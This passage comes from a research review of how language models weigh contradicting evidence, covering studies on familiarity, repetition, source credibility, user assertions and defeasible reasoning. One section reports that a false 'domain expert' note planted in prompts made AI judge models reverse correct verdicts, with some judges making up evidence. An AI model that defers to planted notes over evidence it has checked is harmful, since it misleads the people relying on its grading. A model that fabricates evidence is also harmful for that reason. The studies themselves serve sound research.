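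All nine models tested did worse on the fictional versions. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which raised its error rate by 78%. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, the models' accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Only three models did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same. This suggests that models do better on familiar documents partly because they already know the answers.

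On the reasoning questions, only 1.0–3.2% of each model's errors matched the original answer, the mistake we would expect if the model had ignored the fictional document and answered from memory. Familiarity therefore does more than make models recall the original answer. But a fictional document doesn't name the original subject, so it gives the model little reason to recall that answer. The low rate doesn't show that a model would also set its memory aside if a document made a false claim about the real Apollo programme. Each prompt also contained only one document, so the models never chose between a supporting and a contradicting one.

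In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) varied the familiarity of the surrounding text instead. Their method, P-StaT, tests whether a model stops accepting true statements after reading other statements. They asked 21 open models to judge claims such as "The city of Surat is located in India", first alone and then after 100 statements about other things. Some statements came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used made-up words, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

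The made-up statements were more disruptive than the fictional ones. They caused the median model to stop accepting 51–53% of the true claims about cities that it had accepted before, compared with 17–27% for the fictional statements. For word definitions, the figures were 49–67% and 29–34%.

If models gave more weight to familiar text, the fictional statements should have had the larger effect. However, neither kind of statement was evidence about Surat. A page of invented cities may lead a model to treat the exercise as fiction and answer that a true claim is "neither true nor false", which the researchers counted as withdrawing the belief. The study also varied the familiarity of the added statements, but not of the belief being tested. The belief's familiarity may matter too, since in 15 of the 21 models the withdrawn claims included rare or obscure concepts, such as nard, a plant. But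 the researchers identified these themes in an exploratory analysis and acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate familiarity from related factors.

### Separating wording, subject and answer

Chen and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of wording from that of memory. They asked each model every question five times without documents, then checked how often it chose a true passage over a false one. On MS MARCO, GPT-3.5 chose the true passage 59.5% of the time for questions it had never answered correctly without documents, and 79% of the time for those it had always answered correctly. For Llama 2, the figures were 57.2% and 80.9%. Whether a passage used the model's own wording made little difference in the same experiment, so most of this gap probably comes from the subject or the remembered answer.

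The experiment can't separate those two, because models tend to know more about subjects they have seen often. It also counts a model that gives the same wrong answer five times as having no knowledge, although the model may hold that answer firmly. A false passage made by replacing the true answer may also still contain details that point to it.

A better experiment would have each model write both a supporting and a contradicting passage for every question, then pair each passage with an opposing one by another model. Suppose GPT-4 kept its memory answer 65% of the time when it had written the supporting passage and another model the contradicting one. If the figure stayed at 65% when the two models swapped roles, authorship would make no difference. If it fell to 35%, authorship could explain the whole preference.

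The researchers should also have a third model reword both passages, check that each still supports its answer, and match the passages' perplexity as measured by the model being tested. They would need to leave the answer out of the perplexity calculation, because an answer that contradicts the model's own raises perplexity even in the plainest wording, as with the otters and gravel.

To separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the answer, the researchers would need to control what the model has learned. They could fine-tune it (give it extra training) on texts about invented subjects, such as the Corvane lighthouse. The table shows, for each factor, how the number of "Rowe" answers should change if only that factor matters.

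| Change to the experiment | If familiar wording matters | If a familiar subject matters | If a firm answer matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the Rowe document in less predictable language | Fewer | No change | No change |
| Add training texts about the lighthouse that don't name its designer | No change | More | No change |
| Replace some of those texts with ones crediting Rowe | No change | No change | More |

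The researchers should vary the wording of the training texts and write the test documents in wording that appears in none of them, much as in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment with biographies. They should also invent many buildings and credit half to Rowe and half to Pell, in case one name is easier for the model to produce.

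## How many documents, in what order, from whom

After matching two opposing documents for wording and authorship, an experimenter still has to decide how many documents to put on each side, which to put first and whether to name their sources. Each choice can change the answer. For a rough comparison with the size of these effects, GPT-4's memorization ratio on PopQA in 2023 was about 15 points above an even split.

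### Contested questions and real web pages

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested how models respond to groups of documents, using GroupQA, a new set of 1,635 yes-or-no questions with 15,058 documents. GPT-4o wrote the questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Naphade turned each question into two opposite statements and searched Google for both. Two models labelled the side each page took, and a program picked the paragraph from each page that was most similar to the question. The average question has about nine paragraphs, split almost evenly between yes and no. This material is closer to ordinary search results than the made-up passages of 2023 were.

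Naphade measured a model's prior by asking the question without documents and taking the probability of "Yes", scaled so that "Yes" and "No" add up to 1. One published prompt instead has the model write out the two probabilities, so some figures may be the model's stated confidence. Naphade also counted flips, the cases where a model's yes-or-no answer changed after it read the documents.

When the prompt included all of a question's documents, four models changed their answers on 10–22% of the questions. For a random 200 questions, Naphade then supplied only documents that opposed the model's prior answer, using up to ten distinct documents or up to ten paraphrases of a single one. The last two columns give the average number of documents it took to change the answer, counting only the cases where it changed.

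| Model | Flips, distinct documents | Flips, paraphrases | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 "FL" (Flash or Flash-Lite) | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

All four models flipped more often after reading paraphrases, and Naphade concludes that they treat repetition as consensus. If so, they are making an error, because ten versions of one document provide no more evidence than one.

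The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Naphade gives no margins of error for these rates. If the two conditions were separate samples of 200 questions, the margin of error for each difference would be about nine points, and only Gemini's difference clearly exceeds that. Questions also have fewer than five documents on each side on average, so the distinct documents must often have run out before the paraphrases did.

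The labelling models also rated three-quarters of the distinct documents weak. One document listed as evidence that the diamond industry doesn't help development is a bibliography entry for an article on mining and rice farming in Liberia. Several rewordings of one clear paragraph might well persuade a model more than a list containing items like that.

When Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer after reading distinct documents, one document was usually enough. It needed 1.27 on average, and since it always needed at least one, the first must have been enough in at least 73% of those cases.

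### Starting with one document on each side

In a test closer to the 2023 one, Naphade began the prompt with one document on each side and then added more. The added documents changed a model's answer much less often than they did without the opening pair. If the model had given the pair equal weight, the two would have cancelled out, and the added documents should have changed its answer about as often as before.

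This could mean that the supporting document influenced the model more than the opposing one, as biased assimilation would predict. But the first document added was already the second on its side, and a second document may have less effect than a first, whichever side it supports. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the test on questions about which the model has no prior view.

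Paraphrases also lost some of their advantage in this arrangement. Distinct documents now influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, though paraphrases still had more influence on smaller models in some cases.

The order of the two documents made a small difference. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5 percentage points more likely to keep its prior answer when the supporting document came first. In 2023, order had produced a swing of almost 50 points in Llama2-7B.

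Step-by-step reasoning changed the average probability of "Yes" by less than half a percentage point. But the prompt placed this reasoning after the answer, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning before answering. Some reasoning models do show less bias.

A model's own account of which document persuaded it is also poor evidence of how it weighed the two sides. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each one in turn to check. On 200 questions, the model named the right document 26% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing among nine documents. Some of the misses may be near-ties, since removing one document out of nine often changes little.

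### Are larger models more rigid?

Naphade also reports that larger models stick more firmly to their priors. The measure is called plasticity:

plasticity = average of |P(Yes | documents, question) − P(Yes | question)|

The vertical bars mean that a rise and a fall both count as positive. Suppose documents move a model's probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.1 on one question and from 0.1 to 0.9 on another. The model's plasticity is 0.8, although its average probability is 0.5 both before and after.

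The published plasticity values look like differences between averages instead. Llama-3.1-70B's average probability of "Yes" was 0.681 without documents and 0.688 with them, a difference of 0.007, and its reported plasticity is 0.0074. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, the averages differ by 0.078 and the reported plasticity is 0.075.

A true plasticity of 0.0074 is also hard to reconcile with Llama-3.1-70B changing its answer on 12.1% of questions. With a plasticity that low, its probabilities could have moved by only about six percentage points on average on those questions, even if they hadn't moved at all on the rest. Nearly all of the changed answers would have had to start close to 50%.

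Naphade fitted a separate curve across ten Llama and Qwen models, using 100 questions. The curve gives a plasticity of about 0.12 for a model with 70 billion parameters, 16 times the value reported for Llama-3.1-70B. Plasticity on the curve falls by only about a third between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and size accounts for less than half of the variation between the models. Flip rates don't follow size consistently either, since Qwen3-32B flipped less often than the larger Llama. Larger models may be somewhat more rigid, but the tenfold difference Naphade reports between Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1-8B probably comes from how the values were calculated.

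### Repetition and the illusory truth effect

Naphade compares the influence of paraphrases with the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to judge a claim as truer if they have seen it before. Hasher and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 1977, according to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026). They had college students rate the truth of statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The students rated repeated statements as truer than ones they saw only once, whether the statements were true or false.

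The usual explanation for the illusory truth effect is that people find a repeated claim easier to process and take this ease as a sign of truth. Later studies found the effect even for claims that contradicted what people knew. Unlike confirmation bias, repetition can therefore make people more receptive to a claim they have reason to reject.

The comparison with GroupQA is loose because the students rated individual statements, sometimes weeks after first seeing them, while the models read all the paraphrases in one prompt and chose between two answers. The models might have misjudged the evidence by treating the paraphrases as the work of several writers who agreed, which need not involve ease of processing.

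In a closer test, Bouleimen and colleagues had four small models act as social media users and read five feeds that all contained the same statement. Each model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. If repetition raised all these ratings, the cause could be a general liking for familiar things, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect.

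| Model | Change in truth rating | Change in importance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

The researchers conclude that only Gemma clearly shows an illusory truth effect like the one in people, and even that result depends on the statistical method. In a simpler analysis of the same data, repeating a neutrally rated statement raised Gemma's rating of its truth by 0.87 and of its importance by 0.88 at the more random sampling setting. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change.

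### The same words in more documents

The way a prompt divides text into documents can affect a model's answer even if the words stay the same. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four open models 160 words of evidence for one side of a question, either as one record or split into four. Splitting the evidence raised the probability of that side's answer by 10–33 percentage points. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9–32 points.

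Splitting the text also added headings and labels. When both versions had the same headings and labels, the effect shrank to between 1 and 13 points but was still positive in every comparison. The effect was less consistent with invented product reviews. Splitting text from a single source helped its side in three models but hurt it in Mistral-7B, and some effects reversed when the order changed.

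Repetition doesn't always mislead a model, though. Liu and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ross and colleagues that used questions about fictional subjects and involved no attempt to manipulate the results. More varied documents made the answers much more accurate, but duplicates and paraphrases helped little.

### A government agency against two social media posts

A reader also has reason to care who is making a claim. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models respond to different sources. They used invented people, buildings and organizations, so the models had no remembered answer to favour. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality. They measured how much adding the names of invented sources changed the probability of an answer.

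Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over both named individuals and social media users. The researchers then tested whether more support from social media, the least favoured source, could overcome the preference for government. They presented this support in three ways and measured how far the results shifted, on average, from those with one table on each side.

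| Support for the social media side | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two tables, from two different users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables, from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table, naming two users | 6.2 |

The first and third arrangements contain the same testimony, so a fair reader should treat them alike. The second adds no testimony, because the same user only repeats the claim. Yet both arrangements with a repeated table reversed the preference for the government agency, while the single table naming two users did not.

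This is better evidence of an error than GroupQA's paraphrases are, because the prompt showed that the repeated table came from the same user. It also shows that models can strongly favour one side without relying on memory. The main limitation is that the researchers mostly measured the probabilities the models gave to two fixed options, and the models could not reason first.

Telling models to ignore simple repetition reduced its effect but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Extra training worked better for Gemma-3-4B. The researchers trained it to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and also told it to consider the sources' credibility. When a claim with no source was repeated and the competing claim came from a government agency, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, and the model kept most of its preference for the government source.

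### Claims from users and claims from documents

A user asking a question may also suggest an answer. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared how models respond to such suggestions and to claims from documents. They tested 27 versions of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 on everyday knowledge and school mathematics. Each prompt could include a right or wrong answer attributed to the user, to a document, or to both.

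Correct claims from documents had more influence than correct claims from users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. The difference was usually modest. The researchers divided the user's effect on the odds of a correct answer by the document's effect, and the average ratio was 0.90. Training that turns a base model into an assistant lowered this ratio from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 in the Qwen models.

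The preference almost disappeared when the claims mentioned details from the question instead of following a simple template. The ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.97 on everyday knowledge and from 0.84 to 0.99 on mathematics. So wording can matter more than whether a claim comes from a user or a document.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models could distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones from a single source. When a model's unaided answer was right and the claim was wrong, the model kept its answer only 31–41% of the time on average, depending on the source and question set. When its unaided answer was wrong and the claim was right, it adopted the claim 78–90% of the time.

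The researchers call most of these models impressionable, which is fair, but the models did resist wrong claims more often than right ones. They may have been more confident in their correct answers, in which case an unbiased reader would show the same pattern. A tendency to keep whatever they already believed wouldn't produce this difference by itself.

Training on a mixture of right and wrong claims raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy after wrong claims from 10.7% to 51.7%. But it also made the model less likely to accept corrections. When its own answer was wrong and it was given the right one, it switched 65% of the time, down from 92%.

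### Knowing which source is better

Most of the models above are small or old. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models, including several recent commercial ones, on invented disputes. In one test, two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four. The researchers then swapped the two records and measured how much more often the model chose the answer from the newly reliable source.

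The table also shows how often models could identify the better source when asked directly, and how much the order of the text affected their choices. The last column doesn't show which way the choices moved.

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping records, in points | Effect of text order, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
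| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |

All seven models could nearly always identify the better source, but some hardly used that information when choosing an answer. GPT-6 Sol always followed the source with the better record and almost ignored the order of the text. Qwen3.5-27B did nearly the reverse. A result from one model therefore doesn't reliably predict how another will treat the same documents.

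Repetition had much less effect here than in the earlier experiments. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same report changed them by 5.7. When the second speaker's report came from a separate observation instead, the model's choices changed by a further 58.7 points. The same change of origin shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3. These prompts described where each report came from, whereas Naphade removed that information from GroupQA. Recent models may discount repetition when they can tell where the reports came from, though the username on Schuster and colleagues' repeated tables didn't make older models do so.

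The models' behavior also changed with the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues restated the facts about each source for Qwen3.5-27B, without adding evidence, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points across all 500 scenarios. Organizing the same facts into a ledger made little further difference, but adding a rule for weighing them increased the effect to 64.4 points.

In a control condition, the researchers added irrelevant text of similar length instead. That alone reduced the effect of order from 41.8 to 16.0 points, a larger change than the 15-point preference for its memory that GPT-4 showed in 2023.

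## Whether models judge contradicting evidence more harshly

In the death penalty study, students gave lower marks to a study when they disliked its result. To show that a language model does something similar, researchers would have to establish four things:

1. The model has an answer before it reads any documents.
2. It then reads equally good evidence for and against that answer.
3. It rates the contradicting evidence lower, or changes its answer less in response to it.
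4. It does so only because the evidence contradicts its answer.

Models have stable answers, which Xie and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both checked before supplying documents. The supporting and contradicting passages may not have been equally good evidence, since two passages can be equally fluent but not equally persuasive. The symmetry test on the 2023 results gave only inconsistent signs that models gave contradicting passages less weight. The models also didn't rate the passages in those experiments, and other factors, such as wording and order, could explain an unequal response.

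### One study with two possible results

Researchers can make the evidence on both sides equally good by reversing a study's result without changing its method. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* describes a test much like this. Models read short summaries of biology experiments and gave the probability of a related hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers a gene's activity in certain cancer cells. The researchers took a finding that supported the hypothesis and constructed an equal and opposite one. The models saw each finding alone and then both together.

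On the log-odds scale, the weight of the two findings together should equal the sum of their separate weights. For Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off, the mismatch changed the odds by a factor of about 5.7. The factor was only 1.14 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so these two models gave each finding nearly the same weight whether or not the opposite finding was present.

However, a biased model could still pass this test. If it gave every opposing finding half its proper weight, whether the finding appeared alone or in a pair, the weights would still add up. The test also measures changes in belief, not ratings of quality. In a separate analysis, both commercial models changed their beliefs by more than the results justified, so they weren't resisting evidence in general.

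*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) sets a model's prior knowledge against evidence in pairs of simulated worlds. One world follows a famous scientific law, and the other follows an altered version of it. The model observes both worlds in the same way. If it discovers the law less often in the altered world, it may be favoring what it already knows over the evidence, but the altered law may also be harder to discover. The researchers don't yet claim to have measured a penalty for contradicting prior knowledge, because they haven't completed the comparison runs in the worlds with famous laws or tested a system with no prior knowledge.

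### Asking models to rate arguments

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, did collect ratings. They gave ten models the materials from four political studies of 8,558 people, without assigning the models a personality or party. Two of the studies asked for ratings of argument strength from 1 to 7. In one of these, people read arguments about oil drilling and a bill on young immigrants, and rated arguments for their own party's position as stronger only when the researchers had told them that the parties were far apart on the issue.

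The models didn't reproduce the human results well. Their ratings correlated moderately with people's in the study on drilling and immigration, but only weakly in the one on taxes and education. In at most half of the conditions, the models agreed with people about whether the arguments for or against a policy were stronger.

This doesn't show that the models judged arguments fairly. The researchers inferred the models' views on drilling instead of measuring them. Earlier work had found that most models lean left, so the researchers compared them with Democratic respondents. The arguments for and against a policy also made different points, so a fair reader could rate them differently. Some models often gave no usable answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku did this so often that the researchers left it out of the main comparison in all four studies.

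In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models responded to persuasive messages as a neutral, left-wing or right-wing social media user. The partisan roles made their endorsements more polarized. But a model asked to respond as a conservative is following instructions when it prefers conservative arguments, so its responses don't show how it treats evidence against an answer it learned in training.

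### What a clean test would need

There appears to be no published test in which a model rates the quality of two versions of a study, with the same method but opposite results, and researchers compare the ratings with the model's prior belief. The experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers would ask a model about many claims without showing it documents and keep the claims on which its answers are stable. For each claim, they would write two versions of a study report that differ only in whether the result supports or contradicts the claim. The model would see the versions in separate conversations and rate the method in each before giving its opinion of the claim.

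The ratings should come from readers on both sides, because one result may seem better supported to everyone. A single number can capture the difference between the two groups. If A and B are opposite results, then:

bias = (A's rating − B's rating, among readers who believe A) − (A's rating − B's rating, among readers who believe B)

In the death penalty study, the differences were 3.1 points for supporters and −1.8 for opponents, so the bias was 3.1 − (−1.8) = 4.9 points. If both groups had preferred the same study by the same amount, the bias would have been zero.

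Researchers could train two copies of one model on opposing texts to give them opposite beliefs, as in the test proposed for the Rowe and Pell documents. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* varies the prior without further training. It keeps each patient's current evidence the same and changes only the earlier risk estimate in the prompt, to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. This isolates the effect of the estimate, but a number in a prompt may not affect a model in the same way as a belief acquired in training.

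The researchers would also have to check that the ratings measure quality. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), models acting as peer reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures that they hadn't received. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that model reviewers preferred papers rewritten in more confident language, even though the scientific content was the same, and that the rewording often changed the decision to accept or reject. The two versions of each report should therefore use equally confident language, and some reports should contain serious flaws to test whether the model rates them lower.

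A reader can have good reason to doubt a surprising result, so a stricter test would put the same flaw, such as a small sample, in both versions of a study and ask the model to list the study's weaknesses. If the model mentioned the flaw mainly when the result contradicted its belief, it would be scrutinizing evidence unequally, as Lord and colleagues proposed that people do.

### Changing an answer about made-up words

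*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether models revise their answers when new facts contradict them. The DERELAB program generates reasoning problems from made-up words such as "Kitylu" and "Atool". A problem might give the rules that a Kitylu is normally Atool and that anything Atool is normally Deraw, then ask whether a certain Kitylu is Deraw. The model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown", then receives new facts one at a time and answers again after each. Some facts support the conclusion and others defeat it, for example by stating an exception to a rule.

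The researchers looked at turns where the model had just answered "yes" and calculated:

bias gap = accuracy after supporting facts − accuracy after contradicting facts

A gap of zero means the model handled both kinds of fact equally well. The table shows the gaps for eight of the ten configurations on two types of problem. One type uses general rules with exceptions, and the other uses categories that pass their properties down to their members.

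| Model | Gap, rules with exceptions | Gap, inherited properties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | −0.01 | 0.31 |

The gap was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type, and the researchers call confirmation bias near-universal. But some of the significant gaps are tiny. Qwen3-32B had a significant gap of 0.008 on rules with exceptions when it wrote out its reasoning before answering (extended thinking), and a gap of 0.670 when it didn't.

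Made-up words rule out several explanations that complicate the experiments with documents, because the model has no remembered facts about Kitylus and no answer is more familiar than another. A general preference for one answer word doesn't seem to explain the gap either. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to answer "no" in English whether that means agreeing or disagreeing. In DERELAB, "no" is the right answer after a fact that defeats the conclusion, so this tendency would make the gap smaller.

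A simpler possible explanation for the gap is that models repeat their previous answer and ignore the new fact. A supporting fact leaves the right answer at "yes", which the model has just given, while a contradicting fact requires a new answer. A program that always repeated "yes" would give no weight to evidence on either side, so it wouldn't be favouring evidence that agrees with it. It would still be right 100% of the time after supporting facts and never after contradicting ones, which gives the largest possible gap of 1. GPT-5.1 came close, at about 97% after supporting facts and 3.5% after contradicting ones.

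To distinguish bias from a tendency to repeat earlier answers, researchers could measure whether supporting facts raise a model's confidence more than contradicting facts lower it. They could also look at turns where the model had answered "unknown" and new facts then settle the question. A model that is only slow to change should often stay at "unknown", even though it has no belief to protect. DERELAB includes such turns.

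Some models usually recognised that a contradicting fact weakened the conclusion, but rarely gave the right new answer. The researchers also asked whether each fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the contradicting facts as weakening it, but gave the right new answer only 20.3% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. Guess and Coppock found nearly the reverse in people, who gave a low rating to the study they disagreed with but still moved towards its conclusion.

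The order of the two questions also mattered. When the researchers asked for the label first, Qwen3-32B's share of correct labels on contradicting facts fell from 80% to 41%, and its gap grew from 0.670 to 0.816. Gemma-4-MoE's gap rose from slightly below zero to 0.259. The models may have partly inferred what a fact meant while answering the main question, so a correct label afterwards doesn't prove that they had interpreted the fact correctly before answering.

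Extended thinking nearly removed Qwen3-32B's gap, but GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers and still had a gap of 0.668 on rules with exceptions. The study included only these two reasoning configurations, too few to show that reasoning generally prevents the problem. DERELAB also tests whether a model keeps an answer it gave earlier in a conversation. A model might do so and still give up an answer it learned in training, as ChatGPT usually did in 2023 when it read a contradicting passage.

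### Judges that gather their own evidence

A model might judge evidence more fairly if it could check the facts itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded but Not Immune*, using judge models that graded the work of other AI agents and could use tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. The four judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, and the tasks included fixing software and moving data between systems.

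Each judge first graded a piece of work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the grading with a note in the prompt that contradicted this verdict. According to the note, a domain expert had already reviewed the work and determined "with confidence" that the agent had or hadn't met the task's requirements. The false note reversed up to 40% of initially correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved successfully but still failed the work.

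So gathering evidence didn't remove the effect. The main comparison was between judges with and without the note, all of which had tools, so it doesn't show how much worse a judge without tools would have done. The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often when they investigated for longer, with correlations of about 0.2, while the open models did so less often. Longer investigations don't necessarily cause reversals, though, since harder cases may take longer and leave more room for doubt.

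The experiment shows the judge deferring too much to a claim in the prompt, which the researchers call confirmation bias. The note does resemble the background information in Darley and Gross's study of a schoolchild. But the belief came from the note, which contradicted the verdict the judge reached without it. A judge that favored its own verdict would have ignored the note, so the result is closer to the opposite of what Xie and colleagues reported.

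Differences in how much each kind of note influenced the judge support this reading. A note that stated a conclusion had more influence than one that asked the judge to check for a problem, and notes attributed to a domain expert had the most. A fair reader should also give an expert's opinion some weight. In tests of Sonnet 4.6, contradicting notes corrected 30% of the judge's wrong verdicts. The judge errs when it trusts the expert over direct evidence, such as 200 rows it has just counted.

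To find out how the judges went wrong, the researchers had three models compare each reversal with the judge's original investigation. One of the three, Opus 4.7, was also a judge. In 67–75% of the Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated much as it had before, reached the right conclusion, and then overruled it. The smaller judges more often stopped early or made up evidence. A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the helpful ones from 30% to 12%.

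### Seeking confirming tests and following the question

Research on models also uses the term "confirmation bias" for two other kinds of behaviour, neither of which involves weighing contradicting documents. One is choosing tests that are likely to confirm a guess. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models Wason's number puzzle with new hidden rules. On each of up to 45 turns, a model stated its guess about the rule and proposed three numbers to test. The researchers calculated the ratio of tests that did not fit the model's current guess to tests that did.

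Before the researchers intervened, models in all eleven configurations tested more numbers that fitted their guess than numbers that didn't. Models that tried more numbers outside their guess tended to find the rule more often, both among the configurations that reasoned first and among those that didn't. Instructions designed for people raised the success rate of the six reasoning configurations from 42% to 56% on average. One told the model to propose numbers that were opposite to its last test in some way, and another gave it two complementary rules to find.

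Turning on reasoning almost removed Qwen3-32B's gap in DERELAB, but here it made the model's testing more one-sided. The ratio of tests outside its guess to tests inside it fell from 0.50 to 0.14, or about one outside for every seven inside, although its success rate rose from 33% to 41%. The two sets of results are therefore hard to combine, and they show no sign of one general trait that reasoning strengthens or weakens. Klayman and Ha's defence of one-sided testing also applies less well here, because most of the hidden rules were broad.

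Confirmation bias can also mean following the slant of a user's question. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (Kim and Torr, 2025) compares asking what evidence "supports" the view that MSG is harmful in small doses with asking what evidence "challenges" it. Such changes in wording strongly affected the accuracy of the models' answers. The paper's method, MoLaCE, adjusts the model's internal state by several different amounts and combines the resulting answers.

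This slant comes from the user. A model could show it while having no opinion about MSG, or even the opposite opinion. Kim and Torr acknowledge that someone who asks for supporting evidence may want exactly that. The behaviour becomes a problem when the person wants to know whether MSG is safe and has phrased the question badly.

### Imitation or a shared cause

If models judge contradicting evidence more harshly, they may have learned to do so from human writing. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B readily copy human behaviour described in a prompt. The study tested this using loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

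In one experiment, the models read about people who had either avoided or accepted risky coin-toss bets, then decided on the same bets themselves. Both models followed those people's choices, and it made no significant difference whether the description covered 10,583 people or 43. In another experiment, GPT-4o read a summary of a paper reporting that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains. The model then weighed losses about 1.79 times as heavily, compared with 1.09 times when it had read no paper. When the paper reported almost no loss aversion, the figure was 1.04.

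The summaries presented loss aversion as a bias, and GPT-4o copied it anyway. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they may have been following instructions. The figure of 1.09 is also evidence against a broader theory of imitation, because GPT-4o's training text presumably included a lot about loss aversion, yet the model showed little of it until a paper was in the prompt. Copying from a prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has absorbed the same bias from its training. The experiments also didn't test confirmation bias.

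Other results don't fit the idea that models simply imitate people. People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* found that models instead leaned towards answering "no". The models that Pate and colleagues tested didn't follow people's political reasoning closely. But a model trained on the writing of many people may not imitate any one group unless the prompt indicates which one.

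The alternative is that people and models behave alike because they process information similarly. Both combine what they remember with what they read, but a fair reader who already holds a belief does the same, so this similarity explains little.

In Edwards and Smith's account, extra thinking about unwelcome arguments creates the bias. In Qwen3-32B, extra thinking almost removed the gap between supporting and contradicting facts. This difference is evidence against a close match between the human and model processes, but it isn't conclusive because it comes from one model on one kind of problem.

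Evidence from inside the models doesn't yet help much to answer this question. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used steering vectors to reduce biased responses by 26–32% in versions of Llama and Qwen. The vectors in the two models pointed in almost unrelated directions, but steering reduced similar biases by similar amounts, which the researchers take as a sign of "shared functional organization" between the models. They didn't compare the models with people. The paper cites the death penalty study in its category of social and belief-related biases but tests that category with questions about stereotypes, so it doesn't show how models judge evidence they disagree with.

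Imitation and a shared cause would produce some different results. If models copy what people write, they should be most biased on subjects that people argue about, such as the death penalty, and much less biased on neutral ones, such as who designed a lighthouse. If the bias comes from how models combine stored answers with new text, it should appear on both kinds of subject whenever the model's prior is equally strong. Researchers could test this by running the clean experiment on divisive and neutral claims, matching the model's confidence across the two.

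### Whether the bias needs a motive

Nickerson's account of people implies that a model could show confirmation bias without wanting anything, and the same is true of biased assimilation. Calling the behaviour motivated reasoning would be a stronger claim. Researchers who study motivated reasoning in people distinguish a directional goal of reaching a particular conclusion from an accuracy goal of getting the answer right.

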